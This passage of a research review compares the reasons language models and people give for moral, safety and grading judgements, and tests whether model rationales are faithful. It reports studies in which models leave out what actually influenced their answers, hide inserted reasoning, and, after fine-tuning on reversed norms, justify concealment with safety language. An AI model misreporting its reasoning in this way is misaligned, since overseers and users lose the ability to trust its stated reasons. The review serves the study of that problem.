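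The MoReBench comparison shows a similar tilt. Consequences, harm or benefit account for 36% of the points that only philosophers raised and 15% of those that only models raised, and the philosophers' share was higher in the comparison with each of the 11 models. The absolute numbers are nearly equal, though, with 917 such points raised only by philosophers and 878 only by models. Both numbers are totals across the 11 models, so the same point can count several times.

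Harm thus takes up a somewhat larger part of people's reasons in all three studies, but none of them shows models leaving it out.

The philosophers' extra points about consequences were often closely tied to the case. In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write an anniversary piece about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosophers pointed out that another journalist might write the piece anyway and that the rest of the band may be blameless. GPT-5.4 uniquely raised the journalist's lifelong fandom as a possible source of bias and suggested consulting an editor. A reader would probably want all four points, but the philosophers' points depend more on thinking through what would happen next.

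Zhu and Lazar regard some of this specificity as a flaw in the benchmark, because its rules require each point to be one that most good answers would include. They had GPT-5.4 propose more general wording for points that broke this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro review it. This changed 44% of the points and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3, with no change to the models' answers. For example, one original point was that failing to take medication leaves a therapist with "an unclear path forward". The new version requires answers to address the practical implications of declining medication, including its effect on treatment options and future care.

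The general version is fairer to an answer that takes a different but sensible approach. But it can hide an omission when the specific point was important. If a list for the kitchen scene replaced "the child could be burned" with "considers possible risks", a model could satisfy it by mentioning a wet floor, without mentioning the burn.

### Same verdict, different reasons

Machidon and colleagues tested three frontier models on 500 scenarios. The models matched the human majority on 88–89% of them, about as often as people agreed with one another. Claude and Gemini matched it almost equally often, but the reasons Gemini chose differed from people's considerably more than Claude's did.

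For everyday wrongdoing, the frontier models chose principles that overlapped by 0.69 on average, compared with 0.42 among people and 0.35 between people and all seven models in the study. Someone who consults a second frontier model will therefore often get the same reason as from the first.

The clearest difference between people and models came when they judged excuses. In one item, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth answers, "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people who judged it called it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, the most common explanation was "irrelevant" among people (37.9%) and "morally wrong" among the frontier models (57.0%).

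People and models could also pick moral principles for some of these excuses. People chose promise-keeping most often, at 26.9%. The models chose it much less often, and chose harm, respect and justice more. The difference could matter to someone who wants advice. A man who promised to water his neighbour's plants and didn't may only need to apologise if the problem is disrespect, but he should probably go and water them if the problem is a broken promise.

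The fixed list may have prompted some of these choices, but the models' neglect of promise-keeping is more informative because the list included it every time. The human judgements came from only five annotators with a broadly Central European background, three of whom judged each scenario. Another group might care less about promises.

*HEART*, a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, offers evidence that people and models can give similar reasons for their judgements. Across 1,125 pairs of replies, people and model judges preferred the same reply 78.7% of the time, while people agreed with one another 79.5% of the time. The researchers sorted both sets of reasons with a shared codebook, using themes such as naming the other person's feeling or offering a practical next step. In 68% of the cases where people and models chose the same reply, they also mentioned or omitted the same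 themes. Only the models had seen the scoring rubric, so it could not have led people to these themes.

A match of 68% doesn't by itself show that people and models raise similar concerns, because it includes themes that neither side mentioned. Suppose people and models each bring up a theme in 20% of cases, independently of each other. Both will mention it in 4% of cases and neither will in 64%, which already gives a match of 68%. Themes that come up about half the time would match in only 50% of cases by chance, so the result could still reflect real similarity. The researchers also built the codebook around the rubric's five dimensions and a small set of related skills, so it may have had no code for a worry that people had but the rubric left out.

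The figure also leaves out the cases where people and models chose different replies. In those cases, the models were more likely to prefer warm replies that could have suited almost any conversation, such as saying that something sounds really tough. It would be useful to know whether people mentioned how generic such replies were when they explained rejecting them, and whether the models ever mentioned this in their own reasons.

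An older experiment shows that similar reasons can accompany very different judgements. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used 500 transcripts from a Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 109 students read transcripts, gave verdicts and explained them. GPT-4o then sorted the explanations into categories.

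For the students and both models, the most common reason for a verdict of "AI" was unnatural responses, and the top reasons for a verdict of "human" were plausible responses and an informal tone. Yet GPT-4's verdicts matched the students' only 56% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so they must often have applied the same kinds of reason to different conversations. The totals would also have been more alike because GPT-4o sorted the explanations using a separate list of reasons for each verdict. Both models are long out of date, but newer ones could produce the same pattern.

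### Legal examiners and a model judge

In most of these cases, people could reasonably dispute which concerns matter. An official exam in a technical field leaves less room for dispute because the examiners decide what a competent answer must contain. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the exam that qualifies lawyers to sit on Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates read the facts of a case and draft a judgment.

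The official examining committee marked the three scripts out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. The researchers also had GPT-4o mark the scripts. They gave it the marking criteria and an answer key, told it to grade with a senior judge's critical eye, and asked it to list any deficiencies.

| Script written by | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee's mark for use of law (out of 30) | GPT-4o's mark for use of law (out of 30) |
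|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish open model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The scores were much closer on style and language, where the committee gave 7, 7 and 3 out of 10 and GPT-4o gave 8 to all three.

In its comments, the committee found that Claude's script misapplied several provisions and cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4o's only complaint about the law in that script was that some provisions were "not fully elaborated, though correctly referenced". This is worse than an omission, because it tells the reader that the citations are correct. The committee objected that GPT-4.1 had raised a legal problem that wasn't in the case and supported its reasoning with irrelevant rulings. GPT-4o asked for clearer references to how legal principles applied in that script, which would not have alerted a reader to either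 fault.

GPT-4o came closer with Bielik's script. The committee said the script got the central issue wrong, confusing a ban on supplementing certain documents with the question of whether the offer met the requirements. GPT-4o noticed part of the problem, that the script relied on the wrong paragraph of the relevant article, but gave it far too little weight, calling it a "minor discrepancy" and taking off two marks.

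According to Karp and colleagues, all three scripts named a panel of three adjudicators in a case that called for one. GPT-4o's comments on the scripts never mention the size of the panel, although the answer key it was given explained why a single adjudicator was correct.

Three scripts and one older model judge can't show how often this happens. Legal restrictions prevented blind marking, so the committee knew that AI had written the scripts, although its members said this hadn't biased them. Markers whose totals differ by more than 50 points will also naturally write different comments. But a non-existent article and a panel of the wrong size are errors however generous the marker is.

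At first, the judgments seemed formally correct even to the committee, which found the errors only on closer examination. A candidate who revised GPT-4.1's script using GPT-4o's comments would have labelled the sections more clearly and shortened the sentences, but left the wrong panel in place.

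## Why a concern goes unstated

When a model rates the robot with the hot pan 4 out of 5 and never mentions burns, the concern could have dropped out at any of three points. The model may not have perceived the child. It may have perceived the child but given the danger no weight in its rating. Or it may have lowered its rating because of the child without saying so. The rationale could be word for word the same in each case, and each possibility needs its own test:

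| What happened | Test | Result in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| The model didn't perceive the hazard | Ask about the hazard directly | It answers "no" when asked whether a child is near the pan |
| It perceived the hazard but gave it no weight | Edit the hazard out of the image and ask for the rating again | It answers "yes", but the rating stays at 4 without the child |
| It gave the hazard weight but didn't say so | Compare the change in the verdict with the rationale | The rating rises to 5 without the child, yet the original rationale never mentions the child |

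The tests work best together. If the rating stays at 4 when the child is removed, the model may have ignored the child or failed to detect one, and only the direct question can show which.

### Whether the model perceived the hazard

Researchers should ask the model the direct question in a separate conversation, because mentioning the child first could change the rating. They also need to ask the same question about a version of the picture without the child. Otherwise, a model that says "yes" to everything would pass.

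An omission is hard to interpret unless researchers also test whether the model can identify what it left out. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B name the colours of 50 shapes that it had named correctly without interference. They added marks to the image and a written hint, both pointing to the same wrong colour. The model chose that colour 49 times. In its explanations for those answers, it mentioned only the hint 35 times and mentioned the marks eight times. The researchers hadn't asked the model to identify the marks, so, as they acknowledge, they can't tell whether it missed them or perceived them without reporting them.

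A correct answer to the direct question shows that the model can pick out the child when asked, but it doesn't show that the model did so while rating the robot.

### Whether the hazard carried any weight

The best evidence on this point comes from *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, which traced safety verdicts inside three open models. It used 60 pairs of images. The two images in each pair came with the same request and differed only in one small region, typically under 3% of the picture. For example, the request "Can I start the toaster now?" came with one picture of a toaster with a fork in it and another without the fork. The models judged whether the image and request were safe together. Separately, they answered a perception question, such as whether there was a fork inside the toaster.

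| Model | Unsafe images judged safe (of 60) | Hazard perceived in these |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 24 | 19 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39 | 30 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15 | 12 |

In 61 of the 78 failures, the model could identify the hazard. In 54 of those 61, it answered the perception question correctly for the safe image too, so a habit of saying "yes" doesn't explain the result. Gemma's low number of failures is less impressive because it also judged 22 of the safe images unsafe, while the other models each judged eight unsafe.

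To find out where the hazards got lost, the researchers used activation patching. A model processes its input in a series of layers. At each layer, it has a set of numbers, called a state, for every word and every small patch of the image. The researchers ran the model on the unsafe image but replaced the state at one place and layer with the state from the safe image. If the verdict then changed to "safe", that place had been carrying the information behind the verdict. They measured the effect as

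recovery = (P<sub>patched</sub> − P<sub>unsafe</sub>) / (P<sub>safe</sub> − P<sub>unsafe</sub>),

where each P is the probability the model gives to "safe". A recovery of 0 means the replacement made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the safe verdict.

On pairs that the models judged correctly, the information was in the edited part of the image in the early layers. Replacing that part gave an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57, compared with at most 0.02 for random patches of the same total area. In the middle layers, the information was in the text after the image. It reached the final position, from which the model produces its answer, between 54% and 70% of the way through the model.

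When a model perceived a hazard but judged the image safe, information about the hazard was available to it during the safety question, but little of that information reached the text. The model's internal state for the edited region differed between the two images as much as it did in correctly judged pairs, but its state for the text shifted only 9–20% as much. When the model answered the perception question about the same images, its state for the text shifted 75–85% as much as in correctly judged pairs.

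In these cases, the hazard still pushed the model towards "unsafe" at the final position, but only 13–24% as far as in correctly judged pairs, so "no weight" is a slight exaggeration. When the model hadn't perceived the hazard, it pushed the model only 1–3% as far.

The researchers then tried to repair the broken step by making the text draw more heavily on the parts of the image that pushed it most towards "unsafe". This recovered 32 of the 59 hazards that the models had perceived but missed, judging both images in the pair safe. It also made the models wrongly flag 15 of 142 safe images they had previously accepted. The same change in later layers recovered only one hazard, which is good evidence that the researchers had correctly located the broken step.

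A smaller experiment looked at free-text answers instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The models answered the same requests as ordinary questions, with no mention of safety, and 42–53% of their answers warned of a risk. When the researchers pushed the models' internal states towards "unsafe", this rose to 60–82%, while random pushes of the same size left it at 46–48%. In one request, the user was to wear a particular helmet for mountain biking. Gemma first called the helmet a good choice, but after the push it warned that the helmet was clearly damaged. Some warnings therefore seem to be missing because the models gave the danger too little weight. Half of the images were safe, though, so some of the extra warnings may have been unnecessary.

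Most people who want to test a model can't alter its internal states, but they can edit the picture. In the kitchen scene, they could remove the child, collect several ratings of each version and compare the averages. The edit needs care because the image editor used for the toaster and the other scenes also changed pixels outside the edited region. The researchers had to paste that region back into the original.

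An unchanged rating can also mislead when there are two sufficient reasons for it. Suppose the pan is dripping hot oil onto the floor, and the model would give the robot a 1 for that alone. Removing the child wouldn't change the rating, even if the child's presence would also have been enough for a 1. Arunkumar's family, who were over the asset limit and also owned a home, had the same problem. The solution is to remove the oil first, then compare the pictures with and without the child.

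### Whether the rationale reports what carried weight

A rationale is faithful if it names what actually caused the judgement. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) give a common definition from Jacovi and Goldberg, that faithfulness is the alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. Researchers can't observe that process directly, so they usually change the input and check whether the model behaves as its explanation implies. Turpin, Michael and colleagues began this line of work in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

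Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turn the idea into a formula. For each concept in a question, they estimate two quantities. The actual effect is how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes and everything else stays the same. The stated effect is how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is then the correlation between the two across concepts:

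F = correlation(actual effects, stated effects).

Suppose removing the child changes the robot's rating a lot, but the child appears in only 4% of rationales. Suppose also that making the counter messy barely changes the rating, but tidiness comes up in 90% of rationales. If these were the only two concepts, F would be −1, the worst possible score.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for unstated influences on models' decisions. Seven models decided on job, loan and university applications, each in two versions that differed in one factor. A factor counted as unstated if it significantly changed decisions but the model gave it as a reason in at most 30% of the responses where the decision differed between versions. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often,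 but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair with identical figures, it judged the applicant's debts too high in one version and outweighed by good credit in the other.

The same method would work for the kitchen example. With 50 pictures, researchers could count how often removing the child changes the judgement from "unacceptable" to "acceptable", then check how many of the rationales in those cases gave the child as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues don't count a response that repeats a fact without using it as a reason, so "the child is close to the pan" wouldn't count.

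### When the influence is known

In most studies, researchers have to infer what influenced a model's answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) knew the influence because they inserted it themselves. They gave 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, to three open models that write out reasoning before they answer. The models almost always included a particular item in each list, such as Einstein. The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out, and the model continued as if it had written the sentence itself. Some sentences gave an extreme reason (hatred of humans) and others a plausible one (that pseudoscientists had co-opted Einstein's name). The researchers then asked the model why the item was missing.

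| Model | Lists that kept the item (extreme / plausible reason) | Answers that disclosed the reason (extreme / plausible) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% / 44% | 5% / 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% / 7% | 18% / 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 14% | 1% / 14% |

Without the inserted sentence, the models kept the item over 99% of the time, so the sentence clearly influenced them. But they often gave an unrelated explanation, such as the need to cover a range of scientific fields.

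The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. An answer counted as disclosure only if it restated the reason and presented it as the model's own. The follow-up question was also asked for every list, including those that had kept the item. Excluding those lists could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons from 35% to as much as 63%, though its rate for extreme reasons would still be only about 7%.

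All three models disclosed plausible reasons far more often than extreme ones. Concern for a child is a plausible reason, so the higher rates are more relevant to the kitchen example. But those rates range from 14% to 71%, the experiment included no images, and the models gave their explanations after their answers, so the results don't provide a precise estimate for rationales about pictures.

Which text researchers read also matters. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that when questions contained planted hints, models acknowledged the hints in about 87.5% of their thinking text but only about 28.6% of their visible answers. A keyword search produced the first figure, so it may include passing mentions.

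### What models say about missing evidence

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested whether models know how much their answers depend on an image or a text. In one task, the model had to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. The researchers withheld one of these and asked the model what it would answer if it had both. They then supplied the missing part and compared the model's new answer with its prediction.

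This test covered ten models and four tasks, with each of the two inputs withheld in turn, for a total of 80 settings. In 78 of them, the answer changed more often than the model had predicted. In the other two, it never changed. For the film task, the median rate of change was 70.1%, while the median predicted rate was 9.6%.

Models could also say that they didn't have enough information. When they said this on the film task, they were usually right, since the missing part changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of cases. But they had given this warning in a median of only 13.9% of the cases where the answer changed.

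Some of this overconfidence may have come from the prompt, which said that models were expected to repeat their answer if the missing part would add nothing. When the researchers removed that remark for two models, the median predicted rate on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still well below the actual rate of change.

A similar test for the kitchen example would give the model only the sentence "A robot is carrying a hot pan across a kitchen" and ask whether a photograph would change its rating. If the model answers no, but its rating drops once it is given a photograph with a child in it, it has wrongly described how its rating depends on the picture, even if the final rating is sensible.

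### Rules that models state and then break

In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked five models and 173 people how much of an object must be a certain colour before they would call it that colour. Both groups then named the colours of partly coloured line drawings. GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a familiar colour. In one example, it set a threshold of 50%, noted that an apple was mostly white and still called it red.

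Nemitz and colleagues conclude that people, by contrast, followed their rules, which is a generous reading of the results. People who stated a rule before the task set the threshold at 60% coverage on average, but switched to the colour at about 33%. For those who stated it afterwards, the figures were 52% and 26%. The researchers attribute the gap to people's well-known tendency to overestimate how much of a picture a colour covers. But the earlier research they cite found overestimates of 10–20%, which seems too small to explain the whole gap, and they didn't ask their own participants to estimate coverage.

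When asked to estimate coverage, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 were accurate, so misperception can't explain why they broke their rules. The other three models tended to overestimate coverage, as people do.

The comparison between objects and plain shapes is more convincing. With the amount of colour held equal, all five models followed their rules less often for objects with familiar colours than for shapes, by 5 to 32 percentage points. For people, there was no clear difference. Knowledge about objects such as apples apparently interfered with the rules the models had just stated. Similarly, a model could state that it marks down anything hot within a child's reach, then give the robot a 4 because carrying a pan is so normal in a kitchen.

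### From omitting safety to disregarding it

A model may have considered safety even if its rationale doesn't mention it. The studies of loans and lists show that models often leave out things that affected their answers. Matton and colleagues found a case that involves safety in a different sense, meaning safeguards on the models' answers rather than concern about physical danger. On questions about social bias, the explanations of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hid the influence of these safeguards.

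The inference also fails when the model didn't detect the hazard, because a model can't disregard a child it hasn't detected. It can also fail when the prompt asks for only one main reason, as Jang and colleagues' prompt did.

An omission is still some evidence of disregard, and its strength depends on how often the model states what influences it. Suppose burns affect a model's rating in half of a set of cases, and the model mentions burns in 10% of the cases where they have no effect. If it mentions them in 71% of the cases where they do have an effect, there is a 24% chance that burns affected a rating whose rationale omits them. If it mentions them in only 14% of those cases, the chance is 49%, barely below the 50% expected before reading the rationale. The 71% and 14% figures are the rates at which Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B disclosed plausible reasons, used here only as an illustration.

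A model that leaves out a concern may have noticed it and given it little weight, but the omission alone is weak evidence of this. In the toaster study, the models usually did perceive the hazards they left out and gave them very little weight. The evidence for this came from perception questions and edited images, and a list of omissions could not have replaced those tests.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that researchers are too quick to call an explanation unfaithful because it leaves something out. A short text can't include everything that influenced an answer, so an omission may only mean that the explanation is incomplete. They gave three small models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the explanation didn't mention it. But when they drew 16 explanations for each question, the chance that at least one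 mentioned the professor rose to almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B. It stayed below 50% for the other two models. Drawing more explanations made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or formatting.

This shows that Gemma could mention the professor, but not that it usually did. If a model mentions something in 13% of its explanations, and the explanations are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of 16 will mention it. Calling the rationale incomplete is fairer to the model, but seven times out of eight, someone who reads a single rationale about the robot would still see no mention of the child.

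### Stating a concern without using it

A rationale can mention burns even if burns did not affect the rating. GPT-4o, for example, acknowledged the war-crimes defendant's efforts at reconciliation, but they did not change its rulings. Similarly, *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) tested models that insert pieces of visual evidence into their written reasoning. Changing the written steps changed the models' answers considerably, but changing the visual evidence made almost no difference. The models appeared to have looked closely at the images but largely ignored them.

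A model can mention an influence and still be misled by it. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues used only misleading marks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the wrong colour for 44 of the 50 shapes, and 40 of those explanations didn't mention the marks. When they added a written hint, the model chose the wrong colour 49 times, but only six explanations mentioned neither the marks nor the hint. Someone who counted only unacknowledged errors would see a large improvement, although the model was wrong more often.

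Removing the child from the kitchen picture can also test stated concerns. If the original rationale mentions burns but the rating stays the same after the edit, burns probably had little effect on it, unless another reason was enough by itself. If the rationale for the edited picture still mentions burns to a child, the model is inventing evidence or repeating a stock phrase about kitchens.

### People also misreport their reasons

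Comparing models' reasons with people's may seem unfair, because the reasons people give aren't always the ones that influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson made this point in their 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In their best-known experiment, people chose between identical pairs of stockings. Position influenced which pair they picked, but they said they chose it for its quality.

*Stranger than Fiction* gives three possible explanations for why someone says they chose the brightest pair of stockings. The person may really have seen that pair as brighter, perhaps because its position made it stand out, in which case they are wrong about the stockings but right about their reason. They may have no idea what influenced them and make up an explanation. Or they may take "why?" as a request to justify the choice and look for something good to say about it. Similarly, when a model is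 asked why a robot's action is acceptable, the question could be a request for the causes of its rating or for a defence of it.

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes experiments in which participants fail to notice that the choice in front of them isn't the one they intended.

People have some insight into their decisions. In the studies reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people who chose between options such as homes to rent described their own decision process more accurately than observers did. The observers also did fairly well, so part of this accuracy doesn't require introspection. The choosers may also have drawn on memories of their past choices, which the observers didn't have.

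Nisbett and Wilson's doubts were also narrower than readers often assume. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that they questioned people's reports of why they did something, but accepted that people know what they are feeling and attending to. By that standard, "I was looking at the child" is more trustworthy than "I gave it a 2 because of the child". We can't assume the same holds for models, because Rahimiakbar and colleagues couldn't tell whether their model had perceived the marks.

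If 70% of people mention burns and a model doesn't, this doesn't prove that burns influenced the people's ratings but not the model's. To show that, researchers would have to give people the edited pictures too. The objection doesn't affect the finding that the model omits burns, because that finding concerns only what people and the model wrote.

### Why stated reasons still matter

Unfaithful explanations can still contain useful information about a model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures this by having other models predict how a model will answer variations of a question, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. The gain is

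accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

Explanations did improve the predictions. Larger models may also explain themselves better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input so that their own answer would change. The edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size, and larger models' explanations overlapped more with people's. With the kitchen picture, a researcher could ask the model what would raise its rating, make that change and see whether the rating rises.

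A model's stated reason can also identify the right evidence in a scene even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. For one task, Javadov and colleagues divided a car's six camera views into two sets, only one of which contained the evidence for the answer. When the models credited just one set, they named the correct one 97.3% of the time. The researchers also tested whether each set alone led the model to the same answer. When only one did, it was the correct set 86.9% of the time. There were only 55 questions, but the result suggests that a model's explanation can sometimes be a better guide to the evidence than its behaviour.

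People who rely on a rationale often care more about the scene than about the model. A designer who reads that the robot should wait until the child has moved can check this against the picture and act on it, whatever produced the rating. But a designer who reads only "helpful and tidy" won't learn from it that the child matters, even if the child is why the robot got a 4 and not a 5.

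## How prompts and training change the reasons given

A designer whose model keeps leaving burns out of its explanations can add a sentence to the prompt saying that a hot pan can burn a child. The model will probably start mentioning burns, but its rating of the robot may not change, so the designer needs to check the rating as well as the explanation. The same applies to a developer who trains the model on texts that raise the concern or rewards the model for mentioning it.

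### Checking the verdict as well as the wording

Suppose the model gave the robot a 4 and called it helpful and tidy before the designer added the sentence. The result could change in three ways:

| What changes | New rationale | New rating | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | Mentions burns | 4 | The model repeats the reminder but gives it little weight |
| Only the verdict | "Helpful but a little slow" | 2 | The reminder affects the rating, but a reader can't tell |
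| Both | Mentions burns | 2 | The model may be using the concern, or just taking a hint |

In Posner and Saran's war-crimes appeal, telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy changed little but the wording.

A change in both is the most hopeful result, but it can be misleading. A prompt that mentions burns implies that its writer thinks the rating is too high, so the model may lower its rating for any picture. The designer can check by using the same prompt on the picture with the child edited out. If the average rating falls from 4 to 2 with the child in the picture but stays near 4 without, the model is applying the concern where it is relevant. If the rating falls to 2 for both pictures, the prompt has only made the model harsher.

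Any extra text can also shift a rating a little, so it helps to test a sentence of the same length about something irrelevant, such as the age of the stove.

### Giving a model people's reasons for overtaking

*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's reasons for driving decisions can change a model's decisions. The scenario came from a video of a Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist for a long time on a narrow road. Double solid lines prohibited it from crossing into the other lane, which was empty. In a simulated version, three older OpenAI models had to choose between staying behind the cyclist and overtaking. Most of the experts on automated vehicles in an earlier study had recommended overtaking, despite the law.

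Interviews with such experts also supplied 13 categories of reason:

- safety, rule compliance, efficiency and comfort
- environmental impact, fairness, social appropriateness, cultural adaptation and acceptance
- interaction, vigilance and readiness, continuous control, and the transfer of control

The researchers put all 13 reasons into the prompt as a general policy. They told the model to always give priority to avoiding physical harm and to weigh the other reasons against one another, but they didn't mention this cyclist or recommend an action. They ran each combination of prompt and model 30 times on the empty road. The table shows how often the models overtook.

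| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| 13 reasons, thinking step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| 13 reasons, exploring both options in turn | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the reasons, the models still never overtook when asked to think step by step or explore both options. In the most favourable result, GPT-4.1 went from never agreeing with the experts' majority to always agreeing when given the reasons and either instruction. But in a further test on the same empty road, with no limit on explanation length, it overtook in only 15 of 30 runs when thinking step by step and 23 of 30 when exploring both options.

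The models always received all 13 reasons together, so these results don't show which ones mattered. The deciding factor may have been the implied permission to weigh the law against other things. A model that had assumed it must obey the road markings could have changed its decision because of that permission alone, without giving any more thought to the cyclist's comfort. Removing one reason at a time, or giving only the permission, would help to settle this.

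A model can also agree more with experts without becoming safer. Most of the experts favoured the bolder action, so a model that moved towards their view became more willing to break a traffic rule.

A model's mention of a concern can reveal little about its verdict. Suryana and colleagues required the model to acknowledge that overtaking was illegal, and all 360 of the GPT-4.1 explanations they checked did so. Yet the share of decisions to overtake ranged from 0% to 97% across the conditions that produced those explanations. The mention rate for the law was 100% in every condition, so it could not show how much the law counted in the decisions.

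### Which facts affected the decision

The researchers then kept the 13 reasons in GPT-4.1's prompt, put an oncoming car on the road and varied the other facts. They fitted a statistical model to the decisions to estimate each fact's separate effect. In the starting scenario, a collision was 1.7 seconds away, nobody was waiting behind, the passenger was in no hurry, and the car had been following the cyclist for 12 seconds.

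| Situation | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 12% |
| Collision 8.5 seconds away instead of 1.7 | 74% |
| Another vehicle behind | 35% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist instead of 12 | 12% |

The safety margin had by far the largest effect of these factors, which is reassuring. Time spent behind the cyclist had no detectable effect, although the prompt included both comfort and efficiency. The passenger's hurry made overtaking less likely, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

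The following times tested may all have been too long to show an effect of the cyclist's discomfort. According to research that Suryana and colleagues cite, cyclists become uncomfortable after a car has followed them for about 10 seconds. Even the shortest time they tested was longer, so discomfort could have counted equally in every run. This doesn't explain why the delay to the car had no effect, since their threshold for drivers' impatience, 15 seconds, falls within the range they tested.

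These runs were not repeated without the 13 reasons, so the estimates show what GPT-4.1 responded to when it had them, but not whether having them made it more responsive.

Limiting the length of the explanation also changed the decision. With a collision 8.5 seconds away, GPT-4.1 overtook in 93% of runs when it explored both options and could explain itself at any length, but in none when it had to keep to a few sentences. On the empty road, the limit raised the share of runs in which it overtook from 77% to 97%.

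Limiting the length of a rationale may change the verdict it is meant to explain, which complicates the usual advice to ask people and models for rationales of equal length. A researcher can check for this effect by collecting verdicts with and without the limit.

It isn't obvious which of GPT-4.1's decisions was better when a car was coming. The researchers count the 93% as agreement with the experts, but the experts made their recommendation for an empty road. Staying on the right side of a double line when a car is approaching seems sensible. But 8.5 seconds is a generous margin, because drivers who overtake cyclists when there is oncoming traffic finish with about 3.3 seconds to spare on average.

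### Training a model on self-interested reasons

Training can change the reasons a model gives by default, while a prompt affects them only when it is present. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Llama 3.2 11B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Pixtral 12B. All three are multimodal, but the experiment used only text.

The training material came from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday social rules based partly on posts to Reddit. The researchers used its rules about fairness and cheating. They trained one version of each model on the original rules and another on reversed rules, which GPT-5 mini had written. The models then had to choose an action in 100 dilemmas of two kinds:

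- A personal assistant discovers that its user is hiding something from a partner, such as an addiction, and must conceal it or reveal it.
- An administrator discovers that favouritism put an unqualified person ahead of a qualified one, and must process the decision silently or leak the information to the person who lost out.

"Safety" in this study means protecting privacy and confidentiality, so the results can't be applied directly to burns. The researchers coded the rationales by hand and used software to analyse the wording. They distinguish three kinds of justification: complying with safety, following a moral norm and serving self-interest.

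In all three models, training on the reversed rules shifted the models' usual rationale from safety compliance to self-interest. They justified keeping secrets as a way to protect the user or avoid bad consequences. Standing instructions in the prompt could suppress this pattern or bring it out, and negative instructions easily overrode the safety behaviour of models without extra training. A report that a model omits a concern should give the prompt and model version, because either can change the result.

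The direction of the shift isn't surprising, since self-interest was the main difference between the two sets of training material and the models produced the kind of reasons they had read. The researchers measured this difference with Cliff's delta, which compares every item in one set with every item in the other, and its size was 0.863. If there were no ties, a randomly chosen item from the reversed set would be more self-interested than one from the other set about 93% of the time, because (1 + 0.863) / 2 = 0.93.

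This took strikingly little training. Each version was trained on 2,894 examples for at most 300 steps, which changed only a small set of added parameters. However, the reversed scenarios were 2.3 times longer than the originals, so their length or style could explain some of the change in the rationales.

The safety category in this study is a little confusing. Nguyen and colleagues describe the untrained models as defaulting to safety and transparency, but they present concealment as the safe choice in their dilemmas. A rationale coded as "safety" could therefore support either action, depending on whose safety it refers to.

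The models trained on reversed rules also kept some of the language of safety, using phrases such as "setting boundaries" to justify not telling the partner. A researcher who searched for such phrases would count the concern as still present, but a coder reading the whole sentence could see that the phrase was now used as an excuse.

Nguyen and colleagues treat a rationale as an account that others can question, without assuming that it is faithful, much as an official's explanation can be challenged whatever the official's private motives were. That is a reasonable way to judge what a model tells its users, but it leaves open whether training changed the considerations behind the models' actions or mainly how the models defended them.

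### Training a model on cyclists' reasons

Developers can also train models to include concerns that people actually raise. In *Persona-aware and Explainable Bikeability Assessment* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 427 cyclists viewed panoramic street images of Washington DC and rated how safe and comfortable each street looked and how willing they would be to cycle there. They also picked the factors that had influenced their ratings from a list covering bike lanes, traffic, separation from cars and the surroundings, and could add others in their own words.

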